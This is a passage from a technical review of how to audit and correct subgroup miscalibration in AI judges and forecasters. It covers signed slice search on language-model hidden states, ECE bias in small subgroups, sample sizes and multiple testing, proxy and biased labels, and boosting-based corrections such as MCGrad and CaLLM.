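Slice finders search for sets of cases, called slices, on which a model does badly, without needing the auditor to suggest any subgroup. SliceLine (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) searches for interpretable slices with high error. *Domino* (2022) uses embeddings that place different kinds of data, such as images and text, in one space. It fits a mixture model that accounts for both content and errors, so that each cluster contains similar cases with similar errors, and it describes the clusters in words.

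These tools measure the size of errors but not their sign, which makes them unreliable for finding miscalibration. In the running example, the original judge's Brier score is 0.27 on the long answers and 0.15 on the short ones, with an average of 0.21. A search for high error would report the long answers and miss the short ones, which score better than average, even though the judge's probabilities are off by 0.15 on both. The search would report the long answers even if the judge gave exactly the right probability for each length, because its Brier score would still be higher on them.

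Kobalczyk and van der Schaar designed a search that keeps the sign. They start from what they call the miscalibration field, which gives the expected residual for each input x:

δ(x) = average of (outcome − prediction) among cases with input x.

Its sign means the same as the sign of a residual. Unlike the gap in a reliability diagram, it can differ between two questions with the same score.

Since each input usually has only one outcome, the method estimates the field from similar cases. For each case, it takes a weighted average of the residuals of its neighbours, where a neighbour at distance d has the weight

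e^(−d² / σ²).

This is called a kernel average, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A neighbour at distance σ has a weight of 0.37 and one at distance 2σ has a weight of 0.02, so distant cases barely affect the average.

Everything depends on how the method measures distance. If long and short answers were mixed together, every neighbourhood in the running example would have an average residual near zero and the judge would look fine. The method therefore trains a small neural network to rearrange the cases. The network's input is the evaluated model's hidden state after it has read the prompt, and its output is a position on a new map. Training rewards the network for a high value of

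average over all cases of (estimated δ)².

A map that mixes long and short answers scores about zero, while one that separates them has local averages of −0.15 and +0.15, so it scores 0.0225. The network therefore learns to group cases whose residuals don't cancel. In this example, the reward also equals the grouping loss, the hidden part of the Brier score.

If this reward were used on its own, the network could move every case so far from the others that its only neighbour is itself. The estimated δ would then be the case's own residual, which is +0.30 for each of the 700 correct answers and −0.70 for each of the 300 wrong ones. The reward would be 0.21, which is the entire Brier score and more than nine times the value for the true pattern, but nearly all of it would be noise. The map would effectively have sorted the answers by outcome, which makes even a perfectly calibrated judge look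 miscalibrated.

A penalty prevents this. For each case, the method adds up the weights of the case and all its neighbours. If the total is below 20, training subtracts an amount that grows with the square of the shortfall. This pushes each estimate to rest on the equivalent of at least 20 cases at the same spot. To choose the strength of the penalty and the width σ, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add the estimated δ to the predictions on a separate set of cases and keep the settings that give the lowest Brier score. They use a third set for the final results, and estimate its field only from the residuals of the training cases.

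### Tests on artificial data

On the artificial dataset with three clusters, where the overall reliability diagram looked close to perfect, the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one. The method was given the positions of the points but not their cluster labels.

A harder test used errors that cycled smoothly between positive and negative, up to five times across the data. The method still recovered the pattern in most versions of the test. An ordinary neural network trained to predict each residual directly did well with one or two cycles but failed completely with four or five, even when the errors were large.

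The search was less reliable when the errors were small. In the weakest version, the true log-odds differed from the predicted ones by at most 0.2, which is about five percentage points for a forecast of 50%. In one such test, the automatically chosen settings gave a correlation 0.56 lower than the best settings would have. An auditor can't detect this failure on real data because the true field is unknown.

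### Regions found in language models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to 12 language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets, giving 48 model-dataset pairs. Three of the datasets (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and the medical exam questions of MedMCQA) test whether the model's chosen answer is correct. The fourth, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of responses that humans compared, and the model acts as a judge, giving the probability that a human preferred the first response.

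The clearest example of opposite errors came from Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF. Its overall reliability diagram showed only moderate miscalibration. The researchers grouped cases with an estimated δ below −0.05 into one region and those above +0.05 into another. On held-out pairs, the judge's probabilities were far too high in one region and far too low in the other, even for pairs with similar scores. The worse region contained about 36% of the pairs, and its calibration error was 0.13 higher than that of the whole test set. The researchers measured this error with a smoothed version of ECE that needs no confidence bands. HH-RLHF is already divided into helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, but checking those two groups separately didn't reveal the whole pattern.

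Not every pair had such regions. In 18 of the 48 pairs, the error in the worst region was at least 0.06 above the overall error. In the published results, seven of these were on HH-RLHF, six on MMLU, three on MedMCQA and two on MMLU-Pro. In other pairs, the model was overconfident almost everywhere, so there was little underconfidence to offset it.

The paper reports that the worst region in each of these 18 pairs contained 41% of the test cases on average, but its own list of region sizes implies an average of about 26%. The sizes vary a lot. The worst region for the smallest Gemma model on MMLU-Pro contained 0.7% of the test cases, or about eight questions. But most of the regions are too large to dismiss as rare exceptions, whichever average is right.

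In six pairs that the researchers examined more closely, the gaps were larger than those the same search found in data with shuffled labels. When they repeated the search from different random starting points, two runs agreed on the sign of the error for 79% to 91% of the test cases, depending on the pair. The broad regions are therefore fairly stable, but the estimated error for a single case can change sign between runs.

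The learned map identified a region with above-average error in 80% of the 48 pairs. When the researchers instead averaged residuals over neighbours in the models' original hidden states, they identified one in 58% of pairs and mostly found the same mild overconfidence everywhere. This suggests that ordinary embedding clusters, which group cases by meaning, will miss some of the opposite errors.

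The drawback is that the regions have no labels. On MMLU-Pro, each region that the search found for Qwen3-8B mixed questions from many subjects, so a subject name like "physics" or "law" wouldn't describe it. The auditor gets a signed number for every case and has to read the cases to guess what they share. A developer can still use the number to correct a score without knowing the reason for the error, but can't easily explain the error to users or predict whether it will persist.

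The method also needs more data and model access than the others. The datasets it was tested on had between about 12,000 and 193,000 labelled cases, far more than most evaluators collect for a judge. It requires the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to closed models don't usually provide. It has been tried only on yes-or-no outcomes.

All 12 models were base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained to follow instructions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose them because their probabilities cover a wide range and are often better calibrated. Evaluators mostly use instruction-tuned models as judges and forecasters, and the errors of those models may follow a different pattern. Further training could make a model overconfident on nearly everything, which would leave fewer opposite errors, or it could change confidence by different amounts on different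 kinds of case. In several model families, the size of the error varied more between inputs as the models got larger, so the problem may not disappear with scale.

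## Auditing an evaluator or forecaster for hidden errors

Any search for miscalibrated subgroups will find some even in a perfectly calibrated system, because by chance some subgroups in every sample have better or worse outcomes than predicted. An audit has to separate these chance differences from real errors and record whether each real error is an overestimate or an underestimate.

### The procedure

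1. Fix the use and the population. The auditor writes down which decision depends on the probabilities, which cases it will apply to, and how large an error would matter. If a developer will use a reward model to pick the best of eight answers, the audit needs answers picked that way, because random answers are a different mix.
2. Obtain outcomes. People who label answers shouldn't see the judge's score, which could influence them. For a forecaster, the auditor should wait until every question in the sample has closed. A question like "Will the minister resign by December?" can resolve early only as yes, so the questions that have resolved by June contain too many yeses, and even a calibrated forecaster will seem to under-predict.
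3. List the subgroups that matter, using features known before the outcome. The list should include important combinations, such as long answers about code.
4. Search for further subgroups on one half of the cases. Answers to the same prompt, or questions about the same event, should go into the same half.
5. Test the subgroups that the search found on the other half.
6. Report the signed error of every subgroup tested, with an interval and the subgroup's share of cases.

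Step 5 needs fresh cases because a search selects the subgroups whose results are most extreme by chance. Suppose an auditor checks 100 subgroups of 34 cases each, and the system is perfectly calibrated at about 75% in every one. The largest error will typically be about 20 percentage points, but the same subgroup's error on new cases would be zero on average. The subgroups listed in step 3 don't have this problem, so the auditor can test them on all the cases.

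### Why ECE misleads in small subgroups

A separate ECE for each subgroup gets larger as the subgroup gets smaller. If a band has five cases, all with a 70% prediction and a true probability of 70%, the outcome rate can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, so it never matches the prediction. The gap between them averages 17 percentage points, even though the predictions are exactly right.

| Cases in the band | Average absolute gap when a 70% prediction is right |
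|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.02 |

The signed gap averages zero in every row. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) calls the problem "folding", because taking the absolute value folds the negative half of the chance errors onto the positive half. Folding matters most when the real error is small compared with the noise. When the real error is much larger than the noise, nearly all the estimates have the same sign, so little folding occurs.

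The bias can make two equally well-calibrated subgroups look different. Suppose both are perfectly calibrated, with cases spread evenly over ten bands, but one has 5,000 cases and the other has 50. Their ECEs will average about 0.014 and 0.145. An auditor who compared them would conclude that the system's calibration was ten times worse for the smaller subgroup.

*Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) compared calibration metrics on a full test set of light-skin images and on a subsample the size of its dark-skin test set. Most of the metrics differed significantly. Comparing subgroups at equal sizes removes this sample-size bias, but it also discards data, so a real difference may become too uncertain to detect. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) found that the uncertainty in small groups was often too high for any firm statement about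 fairness.

An auditor who wants to use ECE can estimate how large it would be by chance if the predictions were calibrated, by drawing outcomes from the predicted probabilities, calculating the ECE, and repeating this many times. By this comparison, a subgroup of 50 with an ECE of 0.15 is unremarkable, while one of 5,000 with an ECE of 0.05 is clearly miscalibrated.

ECE also depends on where the edges of the bands fall. Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, point out that a tiny change in the predictions can cause a very large change in ECE. In the running example, the judge gives every answer 0.70, and its ECE is zero. If it gave long answers 0.699 and short ones 0.701, and one band ended at 0.70, the two groups would fall into different bands. The ECE would jump to 0.149, exposing errors that had cancelled out when both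 groups shared a band.

Smooth ECE avoids bin edges by averaging residuals over nearby scores, with less weight on more distant ones. It would stay close to zero for both versions of this judge, so the auditor has to calculate it separately for long and short answers to see the error. It still takes absolute values of noisy averages, so it doesn't solve the problem with small subgroups.

### Combining subgroups into one number

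Some researchers summarize an audit by the smooth ECE of the worst subgroup, whatever its size. Derhake and colleagues object that a subgroup too rare to appear in any realistic sample could determine the result, so they multiply each subgroup's error by its share of cases. Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) do the same with ordinary ECE in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*.

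Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a measure that doesn't require grouping scores into bands and allows for the noise in each subgroup. They sort a subgroup's cases by score and add up the residuals over every unbroken range of scores. The subgroup's error, D, is the largest absolute total divided by the number of cases in the subgroup. Opposite errors at low and high scores don't cancel, because a range can stop where the sign changes. The earlier judge scored half of the long answers 0.35 and the other half 0.75. Its average residual on them was zero, but D would be about 0.10.

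They then divide D by its expected noise,

σ = √(sum of p × (1 − p)) / number of cases,

where p is the prediction for each case. For 500 long answers with a score of 0.70, σ is 0.020, so an error of 0.15 gives a ratio of about 7.3. For 50 long answers, the same error gives about 2.3. When a subgroup is perfectly calibrated, D averages up to about 1.6 times σ, so the first ratio is far beyond chance and the second isn't.

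The final measure is the largest ratio across all the subgroups, multiplied by σ for the whole pool. If the predictions are similar everywhere, this amounts to multiplying each subgroup's error by the square root of its share. The choice of weighting decides which subgroup an auditor will look at first:

| Subgroup | Unweighted error | Weighted by square root of share | Weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|
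| 1% of cases, 0.30 too high | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| 50% of cases, 0.05 too high | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.025 |

Guy and colleagues tested the measure on a model that predicted whether households in California owned a tablet computer. The data covered 134,094 households, and a program generated the subgroups at random from features such as county and household size. They calculated the errors before and after correcting the model with isotonic regression:

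| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| D for all households | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Worst subgroup, allowing for noise | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Worst subgroup, ignoring noise | 0.407 | 0.535 |

The model improved, but the last row got worse because its maximum came from subgroups so small that chance alone would give an average D of about 0.2. Before the correction, the middle row equals the first because the overall error dominated every subgroup's. Afterward, the middle row is more than four times the first because correcting all households with a single curve left errors in some subgroups.

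The measure therefore works best on a system whose overall calibration is already good. When overall calibration is poor, it can miss a serious error in a small subgroup. Like ECE, it has no sign. An auditor can use it to rank subgroups or track progress between versions, but still needs the average residuals to see which errors are in opposite directions.

No single number can replace the list of subgroups. Derhake and colleagues prove that no finite sample is enough, in general, to estimate the most natural candidate, the distance from the predictions to the nearest multicalibrated predictions. An arbitrarily small change in one true probability can move this distance from zero to more than 0.2. One of their solutions is to measure the distance to predictions that are also calibrated on the intersections of the subgroups. This supports including combinations of subgroups in step 3, such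 as long code in the earlier example, where each length and each type looked calibrated by itself.

### How many cases it takes

The usual formula for the number of cases needed in a subgroup or cell is

n = (a + b)² × p × (1 − p) / error².

Here p is the predicted rate. Setting a = 1.96 means the auditor will raise a false alarm in 5% of calibrated cells, and setting b = 0.84 means the auditor will detect a real error of the given size 80% of the time. For an error of 0.10 at a predicted rate of 70%, n is 7.85 × 0.21 / 0.01, or about 165.

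If the auditor tests 100 calibrated cells this way, about five will raise a false alarm. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. For 100 tests, this raises a to 3.48 and n to about 390.

| Error to detect at a 70% rate | Cases needed for one test | Cases needed in each of 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 660 | 1,570 |
| 0.10 | 165 | 390 |
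| 0.15 | 73 | 174 |
| 0.20 | 41 | 98 |

Ten subgroups with ten bands each make 100 cells. If the subgroups don't overlap and the cases are evenly spread, auditing every cell for errors of 0.10 requires about 39,000 cases with known outcomes. Testing only the average residual of each subgroup requires about 280 per subgroup, or 2,800 in all. This smaller audit tests only for multiaccuracy, but that is enough to detect the error in the running example.

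Many published breakdowns are far too small for either. Karkar and Chopra tested forecasters on 25 questions per topic. At a 70% rate, that is enough to detect only errors of about 26 points or more.

Random sampling also requires many labels to study a rare subgroup. If 1% of answers are in Welsh, an auditor would have to label about 16,500 random answers to get 165 Welsh ones. The auditor would need far fewer labels by sampling Welsh answers separately and then giving them a weight of 1% in the overall figures.

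A test may find no error only because the sample was too small. To conclude that a subgroup is well calibrated, the auditor needs an interval that lies entirely within the tolerance chosen in step 1. About 320 cases give an interval of plus or minus five points at a 70% rate.

### The computer-security answers again

Fedorova and colleagues' split of computer-security answers is a good case to test. In roughly 34 of the answers, the reasoning had considered several possibilities. The mean prediction for those answers was 75.6%, but 50.0% were correct.

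If the predicted rate of 75.6% was right for these 34 answers, the standard error of the outcome rate would be √(0.756 × 0.244 / 34), or 7.4 points. The gap of −25.6 points is then about 3.5 standard errors, a z-score of −3.5. Chance would produce a gap this large about once in 2,000 tests, so the result is strong evidence if the researchers planned only this test. If they tested 100 cells, it is borderline, because the Bonferroni threshold is a z-score of 3.48 in either direction. The z-score is approximate with so few answers. An exact calculation puts the chance of 17 or fewer correct answers at about 1 in 900, which would not meet the Bonferroni threshold for 100 cells.

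A direct comparison with the other 53 answers, which had an error of +14.2 points, is more sensitive. The two errors differ by 39.8 points with a standard error of 9.4, so the z-score is 4.2, well above the threshold for 100 tests. This comparison is also more relevant, because errors can cancel only if the subgroups differ.

But the researchers chose this cell as an illustration. Their 39 topics, ten questions about the reasoning and ten bands define 3,900 possible splits, which would raise the threshold to about 4.4. Many of those splits would be too small to test (in one chart, the researchers left cells with fewer than 20 answers blank), so the right threshold is lower. The direction of the errors is probably real, since it fits the pattern in other topics. The 95% interval for the first error is about −41 to −10 points.

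### Testing for any bad subgroup

Bonferroni corrections make errors hard to detect when a search covers thousands of subgroups. In *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees*, Gatti (2026) explains that a test that checks conditions together needs many of them to detect different kinds of error, but each extra condition makes the test less sensitive. He instead uses boosted decision trees to find one promising pattern of errors on part of the data, then runs a single test for that pattern on the rest.

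Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, use a similar split to test whether any subgroup has an error above a chosen tolerance. To look for under-prediction, they proceed as follows:

1. On the first part of the data, train several models to predict each case's residual from its features.
2. Sort the remaining cases by predicted residual, largest first.
3. For each case, subtract the prediction and the tolerance from the outcome, and multiply the result by the predicted residual.
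4. Add up these products in order and record the highest total reached with any of the models.
5. Draw artificial outcomes whose true rate is the prediction plus the tolerance, and repeat step 4 many times. If the real total is higher than 95% of the artificial ones, some subgroup has an error above the tolerance.

If a badly calibrated subgroup exists and the models have identified it, the running total rises through that subgroup and then levels off or falls. The position of the peak therefore roughly indicates the subgroup's size. The artificial outcomes go through the same steps as the real ones, so the test needs no separate correction for the number of models or cut-off points.

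Researchers audited a model that predicted whether patients at a San Francisco hospital would die within a year. With samples of 4,000 to 8,000 patients and a tolerance of 2.5 points, their test detected under-prediction in up to 100% of repeated samples, more than five times the rate of older methods. They found little evidence of over-prediction. Using further plots, they traced the error to patients under 60 with a predicted risk above 40%. In simulations, tests that sorted cases only by the model's own score did worst, as expected when errors cancel among cases with similar scores.

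The test can detect only errors that the models in step 1 learn. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a study of skin cancer detection, therefore overstates the test's scope by describing it as a quick check of all the subgroups in the audit data. Feng and colleagues found that random forests were poor at finding another random forest's errors, because both divide the data in the same way. They recommend using several kinds of model, which reduces sensitivity only slightly.

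Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for the test, as *T-Cal* (2022) notes for calibration tests in general. An even split is a convenient default. Feng and colleagues advise using just enough data to train the models and keeping the rest for testing, though an auditor can't know beforehand how much is enough. They also offer a version that rotates the data so that every case is used for both training and testing, but its false-alarm rate is guaranteed only for large samples.

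### Shuffling, resampling and related questions

A permutation test is a simple way to account for testing many overlapping subgroups. The auditor shuffles the subgroup labels among cases in the same confidence band, keeping each case's labels together, and records the largest subgroup error after each shuffle. After 999 shuffles, the auditor counts how many produced a largest error at least as big as the one in the real data. If none did, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. If the subgroups differ greatly in size, the auditor should first divide each error by its standard error, or the largest error will usually come from one of the smallest subgroups.

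Shuffling tests whether subgroups with similar scores have different errors, so it is useful for finding errors that cancel out. It can't detect an error that all the subgroups share. Drawing artificial outcomes from the predicted probabilities, as described above for ECE, tests for both kinds of error.

Auditors often use the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for a subgroup's average residual. They draw a new sample of the same size from the audit cases, with replacement, and calculate the subgroup's average residual. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This works well for signed errors in reasonably large subgroups. It works badly for ECE, because resampling adds noise and ECE's absolute values turn that noise into extra measured error. It also fails in tiny cells. If all five answers in a cell have the same score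 and are correct, every resample gives the same average residual and the interval has zero width. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, is safer there.

All of these methods assume that the cases are independent, and forecasting questions often aren't. If a party does unexpectedly well, dozens of questions about individual seats may go the same way. Suppose an audit has 400 questions in 40 groups of ten, and the residuals within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The effective number of questions is

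400 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 108,

which is too few to detect an error of 0.10 reliably. Le had to make a similar allowance for trades that depended on the same election result.

The remedy is to treat each event as the unit, by resampling whole events in the bootstrap and keeping questions about the same event together when splitting the data. Judges' ratings need the same grouping when several answers respond to one prompt, or when the same pair appears in both orders. If a subgroup consists of a single event, such as one election, no statistical method can show whether the forecaster would make the same error at the next one.

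### When subgroup membership is uncertain

Sometimes the auditor can't observe a subgroup directly and has to rely on a proxy. A classifier might guess which model wrote an answer, or a language model might label its topic. If the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's errors, they mix the subgroups and make opposite errors look smaller. Suppose a proxy for length in the running example is wrong 20% of the time in each direction. The answers it marks as long have an average residual of

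0.8 × (−0.15) + 0.2 × 0.15 = −0.09.

The apparent error has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.09, and detecting it takes almost three times as many cases.

If the proxy's mistakes are related to the judge's errors, the true error could be larger or smaller than this suggests. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, prove an upper limit that holds in either case. If e is the fraction of all cases that the proxy puts on the wrong side, then

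true share × true error ≤ proxy share × proxy error + the smaller of e and √(e × Brier score),

where both errors are absolute values. Suppose a proxy marks 20% of answers as coming from the judge's own model family and is wrong about 2% of all answers. The marked answers have an average residual of −0.10, and the judge's Brier score is 0.21. The right-hand side is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. If the true share is also 20%, the true error is at most 0.20.

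The limit is much less useful for small subgroups. If the subgroup made up 2% of the answers and the other figures stayed the same, the limit would be 1.1, which rules out nothing. An auditor of a small subgroup needs either a very accurate proxy or a sample of cases with verified subgroup membership.

When a language model assigns the labels, the auditor can repeat the audit with a different model. Fedorova and colleagues used three labelling models, and with each one, adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score on all four benchmarks. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on one model's labels.

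### Incomplete and biased labels

An auditor can sometimes measure subgroup errors without labelling every case. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to do this when the way the labels went missing is known. Suppose the auditor of the original judge has some answers confirmed as correct and a larger set of unlabelled ones, and knows that 70% of all answers are correct. If 39.3% of the confirmed answers are long and half of the unlabelled ones are, then

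0.70 × 0.393 − 0.50 × 0.70 = −0.075.

The first term is the fraction of all answers that are both long and correct, and the second is the fraction the judge predicted. Dividing by the 50% share of long answers gives −0.15, the same error as before. The number of cases required grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups and bands tested. But the confirmed answers must be a random sample of all the correct ones. If users are more likely to confirm correct answers when they are short, the estimate for long answers will be too low.

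Biased labels are a more serious problem, because they can look perfectly normal. The residual an auditor measures has two parts:

label − prediction = (truth − prediction) + (label − truth).

The second part is the rater's error, which collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't remove. Suppose raters favor long answers, so they mark 70% of both long and short answers as correct, although the true rates are 55% for long answers and 85% for short ones. Judge A gives every answer 0.70, while Judge B gives long answers 0.55 and short ones 0.85.

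| | Long answers, measured error | Long answers, true error | Short answers, measured error | Short answers, true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0 | −0.15 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Judge B | +0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |

Judge A shares the raters' bias and passes the audit. Judge B is right about both kinds of answer, but the auditor would conclude that it underrates long answers and overrates short ones. Correcting Judge B to match the labels would give it the raters' bias too.

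Even labeling mistakes that are equally likely in either direction cause apparent errors that differ by subgroup. If raters mislabel a random 10% of answers, a true rate of 85% for short answers becomes 78%, and a true rate of 55% for long answers becomes 54%. A judge with the right probabilities would then seem to overrate short answers by seven points and long ones by one.

To detect these problems, the auditor can have a more reliable source check some of the labels in each subgroup, such as unit tests for code or experts for medical answers. The auditor then subtracts the source's verdict from each label and averages the differences, keeping their signs, to estimate the raters' average error in that subgroup. If raters and experts disagree on 20% of answers, detecting an average error of 0.10 takes about 150 checked answers per subgroup.

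For human preferences, it may be unclear what a better source would be. If the judge is meant to predict which answer these raters will choose, their taste for length is part of the outcome and their disagreements are ordinary noise, but if it is meant to measure quality, that taste is a bias. Kucia and colleagues faced this question when their model gave less credit for length than the human graders did. An experiment that pads an answer without adding content can show whether the raters respond to length itself, but someone still has to decide in step 1 which outcome the judge should predict.

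### A template for reporting

A report should give enough detail for a reader to recalculate the errors for a different mix of cases. The entries below are invented and follow the running example.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System and use | Judge, version 2; accepts answers with a score of 0.70 or more |
| Population | 1,000 random answers to user questions, March to May |
| Outcome | 1 if the answer is correct, according to two raters who couldn't see the score |
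| Label check | Experts rechecked 150 long and 150 short answers; no clear rater error in either |
| Tolerance | 0.05 |
| Subgroups tested | Three listed in advance, one found by search |
| Correction for multiple tests | Bonferroni, four tests |
| Related cases | None; one answer per question |

| Subgroup | Share | Cases tested | Mean prediction | Outcome rate | Average residual | 95% interval | Finding |
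|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 100% | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | −0.03 to +0.03 | Within tolerance |
| Long | 50% | 500 | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.15 | −0.19 to −0.11 | Over-predicted |
| Short | 50% | 500 | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.15 | +0.12 to +0.18 | Under-predicted |
| Welsh | 1% | 12 | 0.70 | 0.58 | −0.12 | −0.38 to +0.11 | Too few cases to tell |
| Long code (from search, second half only) | 25% | 125 | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.43 to −0.26 | Over-predicted |

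## Correcting subgroup errors, and when it is worth doing

If an audit finds that a judge overrates long answers by 15 points and underrates short ones by the same amount, someone can fix both errors by hand. This is impractical with dozens of overlapping subgroups. The patching algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues automates the corrections, but it needs a list of subgroups. Several recent methods use boosted decision trees instead, and some search for miscalibrated subgroups and correct them in the same step.

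### How MCGrad fits a correction

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, describe a method that Meta runs on hundreds of its models. The developer supplies labelled cases, the original scores and a set of features such as length, topic and language, but no subgroups. The method then works as follows:

1. Set aside some of the labelled cases for checking.
2. Convert each score to log-odds. Fit 94 small decision trees, one after another, that predict how far to move the log-odds. The trees can use both the features and the current score.
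3. Add the trees' output to the log-odds, multiply the result by one fitted number close to 1, and convert it back to a probability.
4. Calculate the log loss on the cases set aside. This is the average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened), and lower is better. If it fell, start another round from the new scores. If it rose, discard the round and stop.
5. Fit the chosen number of rounds again on all the labelled cases.

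In the running example, the judge gives all 1,000 answers 0.70. If length is one of the features, the first tree splits the answers by length because the residuals differ between long and short answers. This tree moves the scores about 3% of the way to the true rates, since small steps reduce the risk of fitting noise. After 94 trees, the long answers score about 0.56 and the short ones about 0.84, close to the true rates of 0.55 and 0.85.

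Step 2 includes the score so that a tree can split first on length and then on whether the score is above 0.60, which makes each leaf a cell. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) proves that the procedure gives multiaccuracy if the fitted models can only add corrections based on the features, and multicalibration if they can also limit a correction to a range of scores and the final scores are rounded into bands.

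One round is often not enough, because correcting the scores moves cases into different cells. On four large census datasets, Tax and colleagues' method ran for 20 to 35 rounds. Stopping after one round more than doubled the subgroup error on six of their 11 test datasets. In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on the error left in the training data. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

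### Safeguards against overfitting

Every round adds 94 trees, which can fit noise as easily as real errors. The main safeguard is the check in step 4. If even the first round raises the log loss on the cases set aside, MCGrad returns the original scores. Haimovich and colleagues' experiments confirm that this check is necessary.

MCGrad also limits corrections to scores near 0 and 1 by requiring the sum of p × (1 − p) over the cases in a leaf to be at least 20, where p is the score. Suppose 100 answers score 0.99 and all of them are correct. The true rate could still be 98%, but without this rule the trees would reduce the training loss by pushing the scores towards 1. At a score of 0.50, each case contributes 0.25, so 80 cases would satisfy the rule (a separate rule sets a minimum of 160). At 0.99, each case contributes 0.0099, so a leaf needs about 2,000.

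Tax and colleagues chose the default settings by testing many combinations on 35 of Meta's internal datasets. They found that engineers would adopt the method only if it worked without tuning and didn't worsen other performance measures.

### Results on public data and at Meta

The 11 public datasets had between 11,000 and 3.2 million cases. Tax and colleagues started from a logistic regression and measured the worst subgroup error with Guy and colleagues' noise-adjusted measure. Across a very large set of automatically generated subgroups, MCGrad reduced this error by 56% on average, isotonic regression by 10% and the patching algorithm by 1%. On a short list of subgroups named in advance, MCGrad's lead was much smaller. The reductions were 54% for MCGrad, 51% for Jin and colleagues' tree method, 36% for the patching algorithm and 16% for isotonic regression.

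The benefit depended heavily on the amount of data. MCGrad removed 93% of the error on an employment dataset with 3.2 million cases, but only 4% on a credit dataset with 30,000 cases and 3% on a medical one with 11,000. It also helped that the starting model was weak. A logistic regression misses most interactions between features, so trees that use the same features would probably improve it even if calibration weren't the goal.

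Meta ran live tests of MCGrad on 27 models that already used Platt scaling. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them, which is good evidence that correcting by score alone had left room for improvement. The improvement was sometimes small. Brier scores fell by 0.5%, 1.6% and 7.2% for the three models whose scores were published.

On a second platform, the researchers compared 120 models with and without MCGrad. Log loss improved for 89% of them, with a median improvement of 1.4%, and the median ECE fell by 54%. These models had no earlier calibration step, so a global recalibration might have achieved much of the reduction in ECE. Tax and colleagues don't report subgroup errors for any of the production models.

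### A test on AI judges

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*, from October 2026, is the most complete test on AI judges. The judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, which gave the probability that a human would prefer the first of two answers. The correction method, CaLLM, subtracts the embedding of one answer from that of the other and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. The subtraction removes much of what the answers share, such as their topic. MCGrad then fits a correction from these numbers and the judge's probability. Its inputs don't include labels for which answer is longer, came first or was written by a related model.

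The researchers used five datasets and always tested the correction on prompts it hadn't seen. They compared it with four existing remedies. One is order swapping, which asks the judge twice, with the answers in both orders, and averages the results. Another is length control, which estimates how much the judge's preference depends on length and then predicts as if both answers were equally long. These are the largest errors for subgroups based on length:

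| Dataset | Pairs | No correction | Order swapping | Length control | Platt scaling | CaLLM | CaLLM, biases named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety prompts) | 73,900 | 22.5 | 19.2 | 21.2 | 18.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| ArenaExpl (users' votes) | 53,800 | 16.2 | 10.5 | 13.2 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| PPE (users' votes) | 10,200 | 16.1 | 12.4 | 14.5 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| RewardBench (checked answers) | 3,000 | 13.1 | 10.9 | 7.6 | 10.3 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
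| MT-Bench (human raters) | 709 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 14.6 | 18.5 | 13.5 | 12.3 |

The paper scales these percentages by how common the outcome is, so they are useful for comparing methods but aren't gaps in percentage points.

Across the datasets, CaLLM reduced the median error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best results among the four existing remedies were 36%, 22% and 31%. Length control reduced the length error by 42% on RewardBench, where the labels record which answer is correct, but by only 6% to 19% on the other datasets. This is probably because people somewhat prefer longer answers, so removing the whole effect of length overcorrects a judge that is meant to predict their choices.

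Part of CaLLM's improvement has little to do with subgroups. On ArenaExpl, the uncorrected judge's largest error is 16.11 for position, for family, and across a thousand subgroups generated from the embeddings. All three figures probably reflect a single error shared by the whole dataset, which global recalibration can remove. Platt scaling alone reduced the median error by 57% for position, 21% for length and 37% for family. CaLLM reduced the remaining median error by about 11% for position, 49% for length and 14% for family. The case for a subgroup correction is therefore much stronger for length than for the other two biases.

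Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, and log loss fell by 24%. A correction can change accuracy only by moving a probability across 50%, which reverses the verdict. If it raises a pair's probability from 45% to 60% and the new figure is right, the judge's chance of being correct on that pair rises from 40% to 60%. The paper proves that accuracy improves if these expected gains exceed the calibration error that remains.

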